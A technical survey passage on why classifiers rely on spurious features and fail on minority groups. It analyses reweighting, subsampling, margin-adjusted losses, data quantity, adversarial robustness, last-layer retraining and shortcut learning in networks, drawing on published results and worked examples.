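Reweighting requires group labels, which are often unavailable. Pham, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization*, tested whether larger models do worse without group labels. They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of BERT, a language model, and trained them with the ordinary loss until the models fitted nearly all the training data. The tasks were Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks and MultiNLI.

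Larger models did no worse on the worst group in any of these comparisons. Size made no difference for models trained from scratch. Among models pretrained on other data, larger ones did better on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, while size had little effect on CelebA. On Waterbirds, the worst-group error of a pretrained 152-layer network was about 18% lower than that of an 18-layer one.

The difference between pretrained and untrained models suggests that the number of parameters isn't what helps. A larger pretrained network may help because it measures the bird more accurately, which corresponds to a lower σ_core² and therefore a lower R.

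The larger models were still far from robust. Pham and colleagues compare ordinary training with group DRO, a method that uses group labels to minimise the loss on the worst group. They report worst-group accuracies of 39.5% for ordinary training and 84.6% for group DRO on Waterbirds, 58.4% and 88.3% on the CelebA hair-colour task, and 67.5% and 77.7% on MultiNLI. The group DRO figures come from an earlier paper, so other differences in training may explain part of the gap.

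More recently, *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) compared models trained on images and text together. It tested them on UrbanCars, a set of car pictures in which both the background and a second object correlate with the type of car. The rank correlation between model size and accuracy is 0.52 when both agree with the label, but only 0.16 when both conflict with it. The paper suggests that larger models are better at exploiting context, which helps only when the context is right. However, the correlation is still positive on the conflicting pictures, so larger models aren't doing worse on them. The models also differ in ways other than size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

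### Removing majority examples

If overparameterisation does harm by cancelling the group weights, a remedy has to balance the groups in a way that still works when the model fits the training data perfectly. The simplest is subsampling. Sagawa and colleagues removed random examples from the larger groups until all four groups were the size of the smallest, which left 3.4% of the training data on CelebA. A large model trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best small model, trained on all the data with reweighting, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. On subsampled data, larger models also had lower worst-group errors than smaller ones, reversing the earlier trend.

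Subsampling works where reweighting fails because the classifier no longer has to memorise the removed pictures, while it must still memorise pictures that have a small weight in the loss. In the running example, subsampling leaves 200 of the 1,000 pictures, and the background no longer correlates with the label. R is then zero apart from sampling error, which is typically about 0.1 for the minimum-norm interpolator. An R of 0.1 would give a minority error of 18.4%, compared with 15.9% at R = 0.

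The price is a higher average error on the original mix. Ordinary training on all the CelebA data reached an average error of 4.6%.

### A penalty combined with group weights

Another remedy is to stop the model from fitting every point. Suppose the loss weights majority pictures by 1 and minority pictures by 9, and training adds a penalty η on all the model's weights, including those on the noise coordinates. We can see how the penalty restores the effect of the group weights if we redo the calculation in the section on memorisation with squared loss.

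Let r_i be the part of the label that the real features leave unexplained for point i, c_i the part that the classifier memorises, and u_i the point's weight in the loss. The classifier chooses c_i to minimise

(u_i/n)·(r_i − c_i)² + (η/σ_noise²)·c_i²

The minimum is proportional to r_i² · u_i/(u_i + η/λ), so in the problem for the two real weights, each point counts in proportion to u_i/(u_i + η/λ). When η is much smaller than λ, this factor is close to 1 for every point, whatever its group weight. When η is much larger than λ, the factor is proportional to u_i, as it would be without the noise coordinates.

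In the running example, where λ = 0.001, this gives:

| Explicit penalty η | Weight of a minority picture relative to a majority one | R | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.22 | 88.9% |
| 0.001 | 1.8 | 1.20 | 57.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.2 | 0.29 | 23.8% |
| 0.1 | 8.3 | 0.04 | 16.8% |

The penalty can't do this for ordinary training, where every u_i is 1 and there are no group weights to restore.

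The experiments show the same pattern. Sagawa and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.0001 to 0.1 for their CelebA network, and from 0 to 0.1 for the Waterbirds and synthetic-data models. The large reweighted models then no longer fitted every training label, and their worst-group errors fell substantially. Models trained with the ordinary loss still did poorly on the worst group, and models trained on subsampled data still did well. Among the largest random-feature models, the reweighted ones had their best average error with almost no penalty, so improving worst-group error again made average error worse.

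Larger models sometimes did worse than small ones even with a strong penalty. With a penalty of 0.1, a small model had the lowest worst-group error on CelebA and the synthetic data, although larger models did better on Waterbirds. With a penalty of 10, the large models did better than the small ones on the synthetic data too.

### Different margins for different groups

It is also possible to keep all the data and fit every point, provided that the loss changes which perfect fit gradient descent prefers. Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, compare three ways of adjusting the logistic loss. For an example with margin m, their loss is

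ω · ln(1 + e^(ι − Δm))

where ω, ι and Δ can differ between groups. Ordinary reweighting changes only ω, whose effect fades as the margins grow. The effect of ι fades in the same way, because it too only shifts the margin by a fixed amount. Δ multiplies the margin, and its effect doesn't fade.

Their Theorem 1 makes this precise for any linearly separable data and any differences between the two classes. As the limit on the length of the weight vector rises, the best classifier's direction approaches that of the shortest weight vector that gives one class a margin of at least 1 and the other at least δ, where δ is the ratio of the classes' Δ values. ω and ι don't affect the result. The paper extends this to groups, where a smaller Δ for the minority gives it a larger margin. This is equivalent to Nagarajan and colleagues' proposal to multiply the minority margins by c = 1/δ.

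In the running example with many noise coordinates, we can calculate how large δ has to be. The conditions for the max-margin classifier fix two quantities regardless of δ:

(1 − w_spu)/w_core ≈ 0.575 and (δ + w_spu)/w_core ≈ 2.989

Solving them gives R ≈ 3.56/(1 + δ) − 0.58.

| Margin ratio δ | R | Majority error | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.21 | 1.4% | 58.2% |
| 1.9 | 0.64 | 5.1% | 35.9% |
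| 3 | 0.32 | 9.4% | 24.7% |
| 5.2 | 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 9 | −0.22 | 21.7% | 11.1% |

A ratio of 5.2 removes the spurious weight, while a ratio of 9, matching the 9 to 1 imbalance, would overcorrect. For Waterbirds, Kini and colleagues set each group's Δ to its size relative to the largest group, raised to the power 0.3. In the running example, that rule gives δ ≈ 1.9, which removes only about half of the reliance on the spurious feature.

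They fine-tuned a pretrained image network on Waterbirds for 300 epochs. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs, was 68.1% with the ordinary loss, 70.1% when they changed only ι, 75.4% when they changed only Δ, and 76.7% when they changed both. The gain from ι alone is smaller than the standard deviation between runs, in line with the theorem. Group DRO reached 75.2%, and combining it with the change in Δ gave 79.9%.

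Giving the minority a smaller Δ harms it early in training. When all outputs are zero, an example's gradient is proportional to Δ, so minority examples start with less influence than under the ordinary loss. A larger ι for the minority compensates for this, so Kini and colleagues use both.

### Can a classifier fit every point and still be robust?

Wald, Yona and colleagues argue in *Malign Overfitting* (2022) that no method that fits every training point can be relied on to ignore the spurious feature. In their model, which has no hidden attribute, the inputs in each environment are Gaussian with mean y(μ_core + θμ_spu), where μ_core and μ_spu are perpendicular vectors and θ varies between environments from −1 to 1. The training data consist of N₁ examples from an environment with θ₁ = 1 and N₂ from another with a different value θ₂, and the learning algorithm is given each example's environment.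 The robust error is the highest error over all θ between −1 and 1.

Their Theorem 1 fixes the sample sizes, θ₂, a target error and a minimum margin, then shows that there are signal strengths, a noise level and a number of dimensions for which three statements hold, each with probability at least 99%:

- An algorithm that doesn't aim to fit every point has a robust error below the target.
- The average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, classifies every training point correctly with more than the minimum margin.
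- Any classifier learned from the data that separates the training points with the minimum margin has a robust error of at least ½.

Because the directions of μ_core and μ_spu are random, in very high dimensions the only part of the weight vector that helps on new examples is a linear combination of the training inputs. Each point's margin comes mostly from its own coefficient, as with memorisation, so to fit the first environment, the coefficients on its points must be positive overall. Each of these points adds some μ_spu to the weights. If μ_spu is long enough relative to μ_core, the spurious contribution to the output is at least as large as the core contribution, and the classifier fails at θ = −1.

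A robust classifier that fits every point exists in this setting, such as one with weights proportional to μ_core, but by the theorem no algorithm can identify it from the data. The theorem also applies to Kini and colleagues' classifiers, whatever margins they use, as long as the smallest margin exceeds the minimum. It doesn't apply to subsampling, because the classifier doesn't have to fit the discarded points.

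The theorem is less general than its conclusion might suggest. Its signal strengths can depend on the minimum margin, so for any particular data distribution it doesn't rule out a robust classifier that fits every point with a smaller margin. It also doesn't cover the running example, where the background always points the wrong way in the minority. That corresponds to θ₂ = −1, and the theorem then requires the majority to be more than about 4,600 times as large as the minority. It has no such restriction when θ₂ = 0, which means the background is uninformative in the second environment.

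The algorithm in the first statement works in two stages. It trains a separate classifier on half the data from each environment, then uses the other half to choose how to combine them. The combination must give positive examples the same average output in both environments. If θ₂ = 0.5, for instance, subtracting half of the first classifier from the second cancels μ_spu and keeps half of μ_core. The second stage has only two weights to set, so it can't fit every point, and the constraint affects which combination it chooses.

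In simulations with N₁ = 800, N₂ = 100 and θ₂ = 0, Wald and colleagues compared this two-stage algorithm with five established methods, including group DRO and invariant risk minimisation. With few dimensions, the established methods were much more robust than ordinary training. As the number of dimensions grew, they began to fit every training point and lost this advantage, while the two-stage algorithm remained robust.

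On Waterbirds, they penalised differences in the classifier's false negative rate between backgrounds. When applied directly, the penalty stopped working at around 1,000 random features, where the model began to fit every training point. The two-stage version reduced the gap by an average of 20% at every model size.

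## Does more training data remove the spurious weight?

More training data removes the spurious weight if the core feature is exact and the classifier uses the background only to avoid memorising. If the core feature is noisy, the weight levels off well above zero, however many pictures there are. Both results assume that the new pictures have the same mix of backgrounds as the old ones. Extra minority pictures help in both cases, but extra majority pictures can increase reliance on the background.

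### Exact and noisy core features

The formula for R from the section on memorisation depends on the sample size only through the effective ridge λ = σ_noise²/n. Without noise in the spurious feature, it is

R = ρ(σ_core² + λ) / (1 − ρ² + λ/γ²)

The table uses the scale (γ = 5), noise level (σ_noise² = 400) and majority fraction (ρ = 0.8) of the synthetic test in Holstege and colleagues.

| Training points n | λ | R, exact core feature | R, core noise variance 1 | Minority error, core noise variance 1 |
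|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.85 | 3.0 | 97.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 2.3 | 90.3% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 88.9% |

With an exact core feature, R falls below 1 at about n = 844 training points. After that it is roughly 889/n, so ten times the data gives about a tenth of the reliance. With a noisy core feature, R changes a lot over the first few hundred points and very little after that.

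This happens because λ acts as extra noise in the core feature in the numerator. More data shrinks λ but leaves the real noise, σ_core², unchanged. λ equals σ_core² at n = σ_noise²/σ_core², which is 400 points when the core variance is 1. Beyond that, more data can reduce R by at most about half.

If the core feature is exact, the squared length of the core-only classifier's weight vector never exceeds 1. The squared length for a classifier that uses only the background grows with the number of minority pictures. It is about 0.11 at n = 100, 0.93 at n = 1,000 and 9.0 at n = 10,000, so with enough data the background-only vector becomes the longer of the two.

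If the core feature is noisy, the core-only classifier also has to memorise pictures. At n = 10,000 its squared length is about 12.7, still more than 9.0. Both lengths now grow in proportion to n, so more data doesn't reverse the comparison. Theorem 1 of Holstege and colleagues similarly shows that, for whitened data, the squared length of the noise weights grows in proportion to n times the share of the label's variance that the two real features leave unexplained.

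The table rests on three approximations:

- There are many more noise coordinates than training points. The synthetic test has only 2,000, and with the earlier correction for finite N the penalty reaches zero when n = N. With an exact core feature, R is zero once the training points outnumber all the inputs. A limited supply of noise coordinates therefore makes extra data more effective.
- The classifier is the minimum-norm interpolator. For an exact core feature the max-margin classifier has the same R. For core noise of variance 1 its R levels off at about 1.2 instead of 2.2.
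- The sample has the same correlation as the distribution it comes from. A sample of 100 has only about 10 minority pictures, so R for an exact core feature would typically be anywhere between 5 and 8.

Lim and colleagues reach the unlimited-data limit by another route. For a linear network trained with squared loss on clusters whose centres are perpendicular, the weight in the direction of cluster k has size

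π_k·‖μ_k‖ / (V + π_k·‖μ_k‖²)

Here π_k is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μ_k‖ is the distance of its centre from zero, and V is the average variance within clusters. The share cancels only if V is zero. Otherwise, larger clusters keep more weight even with unlimited data. For the two-feature model with κ = 0.9, γ = 1 and noise variance 1 in both features, their general formula gives R ≈ 0.59, the same as the least-squares ratio. The least-squares ratio shows that only the core feature's variance produces the imbalance, although they attribute it to variance within clusters in general.

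### Which pictures to add

"More data" can mean more pictures in the same proportions, more minority pictures, or more majority pictures. Suppose we start with 900 majority and 100 minority pictures and try each option separately, adding 800 pictures each time and keeping γ = 5 and σ_noise² = 400.

| Added pictures | n | κ | λ | R, exact core feature | R, core noise variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
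| None | 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 2.98 |
| 800 in the same mix | 1,800 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.48 | 2.65 |
| 800 minority | 1,800 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |
| 800 majority | 1,800 | 0.94 | 0.22 | 0.90 | 4.97 |

λ falls by the same amount in all three cases, so the differences between them come entirely from κ.

Adding minority pictures lowers R far more than adding the same number of pictures in the original mix. For an exact core feature, adding 100 minority pictures lowers R to 0.38, and reaching that value with the original mix would take about 1,300 pictures. For a noisy core feature, adding 100 lowers R to 1.42, which no number of pictures in the original mix could do. Adding more than 800 makes the former minority the larger group, and R becomes negative.

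Adding only majority pictures lowers λ, but it also strengthens the correlation. If the core feature is exact, the two effects nearly cancel. With k minority pictures and an ever larger majority, R approaches

σ_noise² / (4k + σ_noise²/γ²)

This is 0.96 for k = 100, slightly worse than at the start. If the core feature is noisy, R grows without limit. With 9,900 majority pictures and the same 100 minority pictures, R is about 25. Collecting more majority pictures can therefore do considerable harm.

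*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on training sets of a fixed size. The share of examples built around spurious correlations rose from 0% to 100%, and random benchmark examples made up the rest. As that share rose, both models became more accurate on held-out examples of the spurious kind and less accurate on ordinary ones. The quantity of data can't explain either result, because it stayed the same. The trade-off resembles the effect of giving the minority too much weight, although these models aren't linear classifiers trained from zero.

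### Does a geometric skew survive more data?

For an exact core feature, the table predicts that more pictures in the same mix will remove the spurious weight. The argument about geometric skew in Nagarajan and colleagues seems to predict the opposite. They found that the norm a classifier needs to fit the data without the spurious feature grows with the number of training points. Suppose it grows like n^q. The minority is a fixed share 1 − κ of the data, so the ratio of the minority's norm to the whole set's is

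r = (1 − κ)^q

The sharper version of the lower bound, 1 − 2r, doesn't depend on n. At κ = 0.9 it is positive for any q above about 0.30, so the max-margin classifier would keep a positive spurious weight at every sample size.

The two predictions differ because they rest on different assumptions about how the norm grows with n. With an exact core feature, the norm stops growing, because the squared norm of the shortest core-only classifier, including whatever it memorises, is 1/(1 + λ), which can't exceed 1. The ratio r rises from 0.53 at n = 1,000 to 0.86 at n = 10,000 and approaches 1, so more data alone removes this skew. With core noise of variance 1, the squared norm keeps growing in proportion to n, and r settles near √0.1 ≈ 0.32. In that case, both approaches predict that the classifier keeps relying on the spurious feature.

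In the third case, the core feature always has the right sign but varies in size. In the earlier example with evenly spread readings, the norm grows in proportion to n, and w_spu stays near 0.8 whatever the sample size. The core weight grows from about 90 at n = 1,000 to about 900 at n = 10,000, so R falls from 0.009 to 0.0009. More data therefore does not remove the spurious weight, but the weight has almost no effect on new pictures.

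To find out which prediction holds for a real dataset, we would need to increase n at fixed κ and measure both r and the minority error. If r approaches 1, more data is removing the skew. If r stays well below 1, we can use the minority error to tell whether the norm is growing because of a larger core weight, which makes the background matter less, or because of memorisation, which doesn't. In their main plots, Nagarajan and colleagues vary n when measuring the norm but κ when measuring test accuracy, so those plots don't show which prediction holds.

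More data affects the statistical skew only by lengthening training. On the four-point task, R depends only on κ and the training time t. If the number of passes through the data and the batch size are fixed, ten times the data means ten times as many gradient steps. Raising t from 1,000 to 10,000 lowers R only from 0.17 to 0.13.

### Why throwing data away can help

Subsampling improves worst-group error even though it discards most of the majority group's examples. In the formula for R, it raises λ but reduces ρ to zero. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives a geometric reason for the improvement that doesn't depend on memorisation and partly explains the growing norms.

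The max-margin boundary lies halfway between the convex hulls of the two classes. A class's convex hull is the smallest convex region containing all its training points, so only the outermost points determine its shape. Chaudhuri and colleagues model each group as a round cloud of points. The clouds for cows on grass and cows on sand have the same distribution, but their centres are 2b apart, where b is the strength of the background signal. If the distribution has tails, as a Gaussian does, a larger sample extends further from its centre, so the grass cloud, which has more points, has a larger radius than the sand cloud.

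If the grass cloud's radius exceeds the sand cloud's by more than 2b, the sand cloud lies inside the grass cloud and does not affect the boundary. The max-margin classifier is then the same as if there were no cows on sand, and it uses the background in proportion to its signal. This is the idea behind their Theorem 6, which also shows that subsampling gives a lower worst-group error under this condition. Subsampling makes the radii equal, so both clouds affect the boundary and the classifier does not use the background.

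If the distribution has a hard edge, as a uniform distribution does, large and small samples extend nearly the same distance. The paper's Theorem 7 shows that in this case the max-margin classifier approaches the core-only classifier as both groups grow, so discarding data isn't necessary.

If the mix stays fixed, adding training data lowers the upper bound on the background weight, but extremely slowly. For a weight vector of length 1, this bound is the difference in radius divided by 2b. With Gaussian tails and nine cows on grass for every cow on sand, the difference is about 0.79 standard deviations for 1,000 pictures, 0.54 for 100,000 and 0.44 for 10 million.

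The theorem doesn't establish a serious failure, though. It requires separable data, so the core signal has to exceed the most extreme noise in the training set. In the paper's Gaussian example, the condition of Theorem 6 keeps R below 1/6, and both classifiers make very few errors on new minority points. The minority's share in that example can also shrink towards zero as the data grow.

Chaudhuri and colleagues then tested subsampling on image data, with a linear classifier on the output of a fine-tuned network. They repeated the test using only the four principal components that explain about 99% of the variance in that output.

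| Dataset and inputs | Worst-group accuracy, all data | Worst-group accuracy, subsampled |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, all coordinates | 63% | 88% |
| Waterbirds, four components | 66% | 89% |
| CelebA, all coordinates | 36% | 83% |
| CelebA, four components | 40% | 83% |

A linear classifier with four inputs has almost no capacity to memorise thousands of pictures, so subsampling can help it even without memorisation. But subsampling also removes the correlation between background and label, which should help by itself under the information explanation, so the results don't show that the tails are the cause. The groups' histograms have visible tails, which is consistent with the geometric account but doesn't show how much of the benefit it explains.

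### Data requirements for adversarial robustness

Research on adversarial examples also distinguishes weaknesses caused by a small sample from those that remain with unlimited data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study the first kind in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Their input has d coordinates, each with its own mean of typical size 1, whose sign flips with the label, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation proportional to d^(1/4). Multiplying a single training example by its label gives a weight vector that reaches 99% standard accuracy, because the noise in the weights mostly cancels out on a new input.

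An adversary can prevent this cancellation by changing every coordinate by ε in the worst direction. This reduces the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, and noise in the weights makes that sum larger. Suppose d = 10,000, with means of ±1 and a noise standard deviation of 3. With one training example, the average margin on an unmodified input is 10,000 and the adversary can subtract about 25,000ε, so the average margin reaches zero at ε ≈ 0.4. If the weights are instead the average of 100 examples, each multiplied by its label, most of the noise averages out and the average margin stays positive until ε is nearly 1.

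For a small constant ε, Schmidt and colleagues prove that on the order of √d examples are enough for 99% robust accuracy. They also prove that no algorithm, linear or not, can do much better than chance with fewer than about √d/ln d examples. Their proof of the lower bound applies one fixed change to each class, chosen without looking at the classifier, so the result also covers some ordinary distribution shifts between training and testing.

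Whether robustness requires more training examples depends on the data and the classifier. In a second model, where each coordinate is +1 or −1, linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate back to +1 or −1 needs no more examples for robust accuracy than for standard accuracy.

Their image experiments show a similar gap. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network fitted the whole training set even under attack, but its test accuracy was 47% under attack, compared with about 87% on unmodified images. On SVHN, standard accuracy stopped improving with more data well before robust accuracy did.

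In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the conflict between standard and robust accuracy remains even with unlimited data, just as R stays positive in the table when the core feature is noisy. They note that a small sample can also make a classifier use features that match the label only by chance. More data removes the weight on those features, but not the weight on weak features that are informative.

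Tsipras and colleagues also measured standard accuracy at different training-set sizes on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. With few examples, adversarial training raised standard accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. This advantage shrank as the training set grew, and eventually the adversarially trained networks were less accurate than ordinary ones. They argue that the modified images act as useful extra training examples when data is scarce, but that with plenty of data, avoiding the brittle features lowers accuracy more than the extra examples raise it.

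Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, go further and report that more data can reduce an adversarially trained classifier's performance on unmodified inputs. Their features are Gaussian with mean μy and standard deviation σ, the loss is −y·f(x), and no weight can exceed a limit W in size. They describe three regimes:

- If ε is well below μ, more data always helps.
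- If ε is slightly below μ, the test loss falls, then rises, then falls again as the sample grows.
- If ε is at least μ, the test loss eventually rises with every added example.

The training problem can be solved directly. Let ū be the average of y·x for one feature over the training set. Adversarial training gives the feature a weight of size W, with the sign of ū, if ū is larger than ε in absolute value, and a weight of zero otherwise. The average weight over many training sets is then

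W · [Φ(√n(μ − ε)/σ) + Φ(√n(μ + ε)/σ) − 1]

When ε is below μ, this rises with every added example, so more data should always help and the middle regime shouldn't exist. The fall, rise and fall does appear if the classifier reverses the weight, instead of setting it to zero, whenever |ū| < ε. It is therefore doubtful that the middle regime exists for the training problem as the paper defines it.

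The result for strong adversaries does hold when ε is above μ. With μ = 1, σ = 2 and ε = 1.5, the average weight is 0.32W for 2 training examples, 0.16W for 16 and 0.006W for 100. In a small sample, ū often exceeds ε by chance, and the classifier uses the feature. In a larger sample, ū is usually closer to μ and therefore below ε, so the adversary can reverse the feature and its weight goes to zero. Adversarial training is meant to remove such a feature, though this worsens performance on unmodified inputs, where the feature was informative.

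## Do the linear results hold for neural networks?

The linear results describe the last layer of a neural network well, but they don't explain which features that layer receives. The earlier layers turn the input into a list of numbers, the hidden features, and the last layer computes a weighted sum of them. If the hidden features stay fixed, the four explanations apply directly. This is probably why reweighting lost its effect in large image networks, and why duplicating majority images made networks less robust. But gradient descent also changes the hidden features during training, which can produce failures that the two-feature model doesn't predict.

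### Retraining the last layer

A network that labels birds by their background may still have learned to recognise the birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They trained a network as usual, froze everything except the last layer, and trained a new last layer on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group. This retraining takes little compute, and it matched or beat the best existing methods on standard benchmarks.

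If the hidden features measure both the bird and the background, the two-feature model predicts this result, because balancing the groups removes the reason to use the background.

In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) give an extreme example, using pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a photograph of a car or truck. The vehicle determines the label, and the digit matches the label 95% of the time. They trained an image network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a random batch of examples, and its worst-group accuracy was 0.8%. Retraining the last layer on balanced data raised this to 71.0%, so the hidden features contained a lot of information about the vehicle that the original last layer barely used.

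Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, found that retraining achieved this in their networks mainly by shrinking the last-layer weights on the hidden units that computed the spurious features. These units were largely separate from those that computed the core features. Retraining on the original, unbalanced data also helped when they added a strong penalty on the sum of the absolute weights.

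The two-feature model can explain this too. If the core feature is exact, the loss is squared, and γρ is at most 1, a penalty on absolute weights shrinks the core weight but keeps the spurious weight at zero, whereas a ridge penalty makes the spurious weight positive.

### Retraining on unbalanced data

The linear theory predicts little benefit from retraining on held-out data with the same mix of groups as the training data, because the same distribution leads to the same weights. However, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) reported in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* that retraining could help without balanced groups.

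Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, first suspected that retraining the last layer on held-out examples works because of neural collapse, in which the hidden features of all training examples in a class shrink towards a single point. The majority group would dominate that point and bias the original last layer. The features of held-out examples would not have collapsed, so a last layer retrained on them could find a better max-margin boundary.

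Their experiments on four benchmarks didn't support this idea. Neural collapse did not seem to occur within the usual training time, and the retrained layer approached the max-margin classifier extremely slowly. The smallest margin also predicted group accuracy poorly. The theorems about memorisation and geometric skew therefore describe a limit that ordinary retraining doesn't reach.

Group balance explained the results much better. Retraining did no better than ordinary training when the held-out set had the same balance as the training set, but did much better when the held-out set was more balanced. When the amount of data and the balance were equal, the worst-group accuracies of retrained and ordinarily trained networks had a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, confirming the linear prediction.

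Some methods balance the groups without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting, for example, gives each held-out example a weight proportional to e^(−sp), where p is the probability that the first network assigned to the correct label and s is a constant. In the running example, the logistic classifier gives the correct label a probability of about 0.45 for an average minority picture and 0.985 for an average majority picture. With s ≈ 4.1, the minority picture gets nine times the weight of the majority picture, as full balancing requires.

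### A core feature that no linear classifier can use

All of this assumes that the network has learned the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that it may not learn the core feature even when that feature determines the label exactly.

Each input has d coordinates, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two coordinates differ and −1 if they agree, a rule known as XOR (exclusive or). The third coordinate is the spurious feature, which equals the label with probability κ. The rest are noise. Neither of the first two coordinates correlates with the label on its own, so the best weighted sum of the inputs uses only the spurious coordinate. A network can compute the core feature from four hidden units, as

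½ · (|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|)

The proof covers a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. SGD trains both layers on the logistic loss, with new examples at every step. Training has three phases:

- **Phase Ia** is very short. In each hidden unit, the weight on the spurious coordinate comes to have the same sign as the unit's output weight.
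- **Phase Ib** is longer but still a small part of training. The spurious weights grow exponentially. The core weights also grow in proportion to their size, but they start far behind, because their initial push from the data is smaller by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's prediction is almost always the spurious coordinate.
- **Phase II** takes up most of training. Majority examples have margins near some value m, and minority examples have margins near −m. The large majority margins slow the growth of the core weights by a factor of about e^(−m).

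For large d, the network ends up near 100% accuracy on the majority and near 0% on the minority. By then it has been trained on at least about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the spurious coordinate.

The theorem requires the minority share 1 − κ to shrink faster than 1/ln d as d grows. The reason is in phase II, where the spurious weights grow at a rate proportional to

κ − 1/(1 + e^(−m))

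This reaches zero at m = ln(κ/(1 − κ)), the logistic spurious weight from the information explanation. The assumption ensures that training ends before m reaches that value. The results for phases Ia and Ib hold for a fixed minority share.

The two-feature model predicts almost no reliance on the spurious feature when the core feature is exact and γ = 1. The XOR theorem changes this prediction, because an exact core feature can be unavailable to the last layer until the network forms hidden units for it. Until then, the last layer acts like a linear classifier whose core feature is pure noise.

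### Whether the network recovers

For a fixed minority share, LaBonte and Muthukumar have simulations and a simplified calculation, but no full proof. In simulations with a large enough minority, some hidden units eventually learned the core feature while others kept the spurious one, and the network classified both groups correctly.

The simplified calculation follows a single hidden unit after its spurious weight has levelled off. The core weight then grows exponentially at the rate

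2κ(1 − κ) · ln(κ/(1 − κ))

The next table applies this to a core weight that starts at 0.01. Training time is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps.

| Majority fraction κ | Growth rate | Time until the core weight overtakes the spurious weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.41 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 13 |
| 0.99 | 0.09 | 59 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | 404 |

These times leave out the interactions between units, so they show how the delay depends on κ but not how long a real network would take. Still, the core weight here starts far behind but grows exponentially, whereas in the linear four-point task it leads from the start and R declines only like 1/ln t.

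### Complexity and the speed of learning

Qiu and colleagues measured this delay for many pairs of features. Some features are parities, which are products of several ±1 inputs and become much harder to learn as the number of inputs grows. Others are staircases, which combine products of increasing length, so that learning the short products helps with the longer ones. The core feature always equals the label. The researchers trained a two-layer network on new examples and counted the epochs until its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the core feature.

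Qiu and colleagues found that simpler spurious features delayed core learning more, though even a spurious feature nearly as complex as the core feature caused some delay. Raising κ had little effect on the delay up to a threshold, then increased it steeply. The calculated times in the table follow a similar pattern. The linear four-point task does not predict this threshold, since its final spurious weight rises steadily with κ from 0.5 onwards.

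The networks kept the spurious feature even after they had learned the core feature well, and their last-layer weights on the spurious feature stayed stable, especially at high κ. This matches the exact solution for the four points, where the spurious weight rises to a limit and never falls.

With staircase features, the networks learned both features at the same time. Several methods for finding minority examples without group labels assume that a network learns the spurious feature first, so they train it briefly and look for its errors. The staircase results show that this assumption can be wrong.

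These tasks also bear on the claim that geometric and statistical skews explain failure on easy-to-learn tasks. Qiu and colleagues say their data satisfy Nagarajan and colleagues' five constraints, though one may not hold if the spurious feature is unbalanced. But no weighted sum of the inputs can compute a parity of two or more of them, and a network needs time to form hidden units that can. So satisfying the constraints doesn't make a task easy for a network, and the claim about skews is best limited to linear classifiers that receive the core feature directly.

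### Scale in nonlinear and deep networks

Hermann and colleagues found that scale had little effect on their linear models, as the formula for R predicts when inputs have no noise coordinates. Scale had a much larger effect on their nonlinear networks.

In one comparison, the core and spurious features each predicted the label 90% of the time, but the spurious feature had 32 times the scale of the core feature. Networks with ReLU or tanh units showed more shortcut bias than a linear network of the same depth and width. In another comparison, the spurious feature predicted the label only 85% of the time but had 64 times the scale of the core feature, and the bias grew with the number of layers.

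Hermann and colleagues support this with a theorem for very wide two-layer ReLU networks, whose training resembles regression on a fixed set of nonlinear features. Let a_core and a_spu be the scales of the two features, and μ_core and μ_spu their average distances from zero in units of their noise. The network is more sensitive to the spurious feature whenever

a_spu · μ_spu > a_core · μ_core

For features that are right 90% and 85% of the time, μ is 1.28 and 1.04, so a scale ratio of about 1.24 is enough.

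The theorem gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. The network's sensitivities to the two features are equal up to the eighth derivative of the measure that Hermann and colleagues use, and differ only at the ninth. The proof also assumes little noise and replaces the network's exact kernel, which measures the similarity of two inputs, with a quadratic approximation. The experiments are therefore better evidence that the effect is large.

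A possible cause is the ridge effect that Bombari and Mondelli found for nonlinear features, since scale matters in the formula for R when λ is large. But their argument holds only if the nonlinear parts of different examples are nearly orthogonal, which is doubtful for Hermann and colleagues' inputs because they vary in only two directions.

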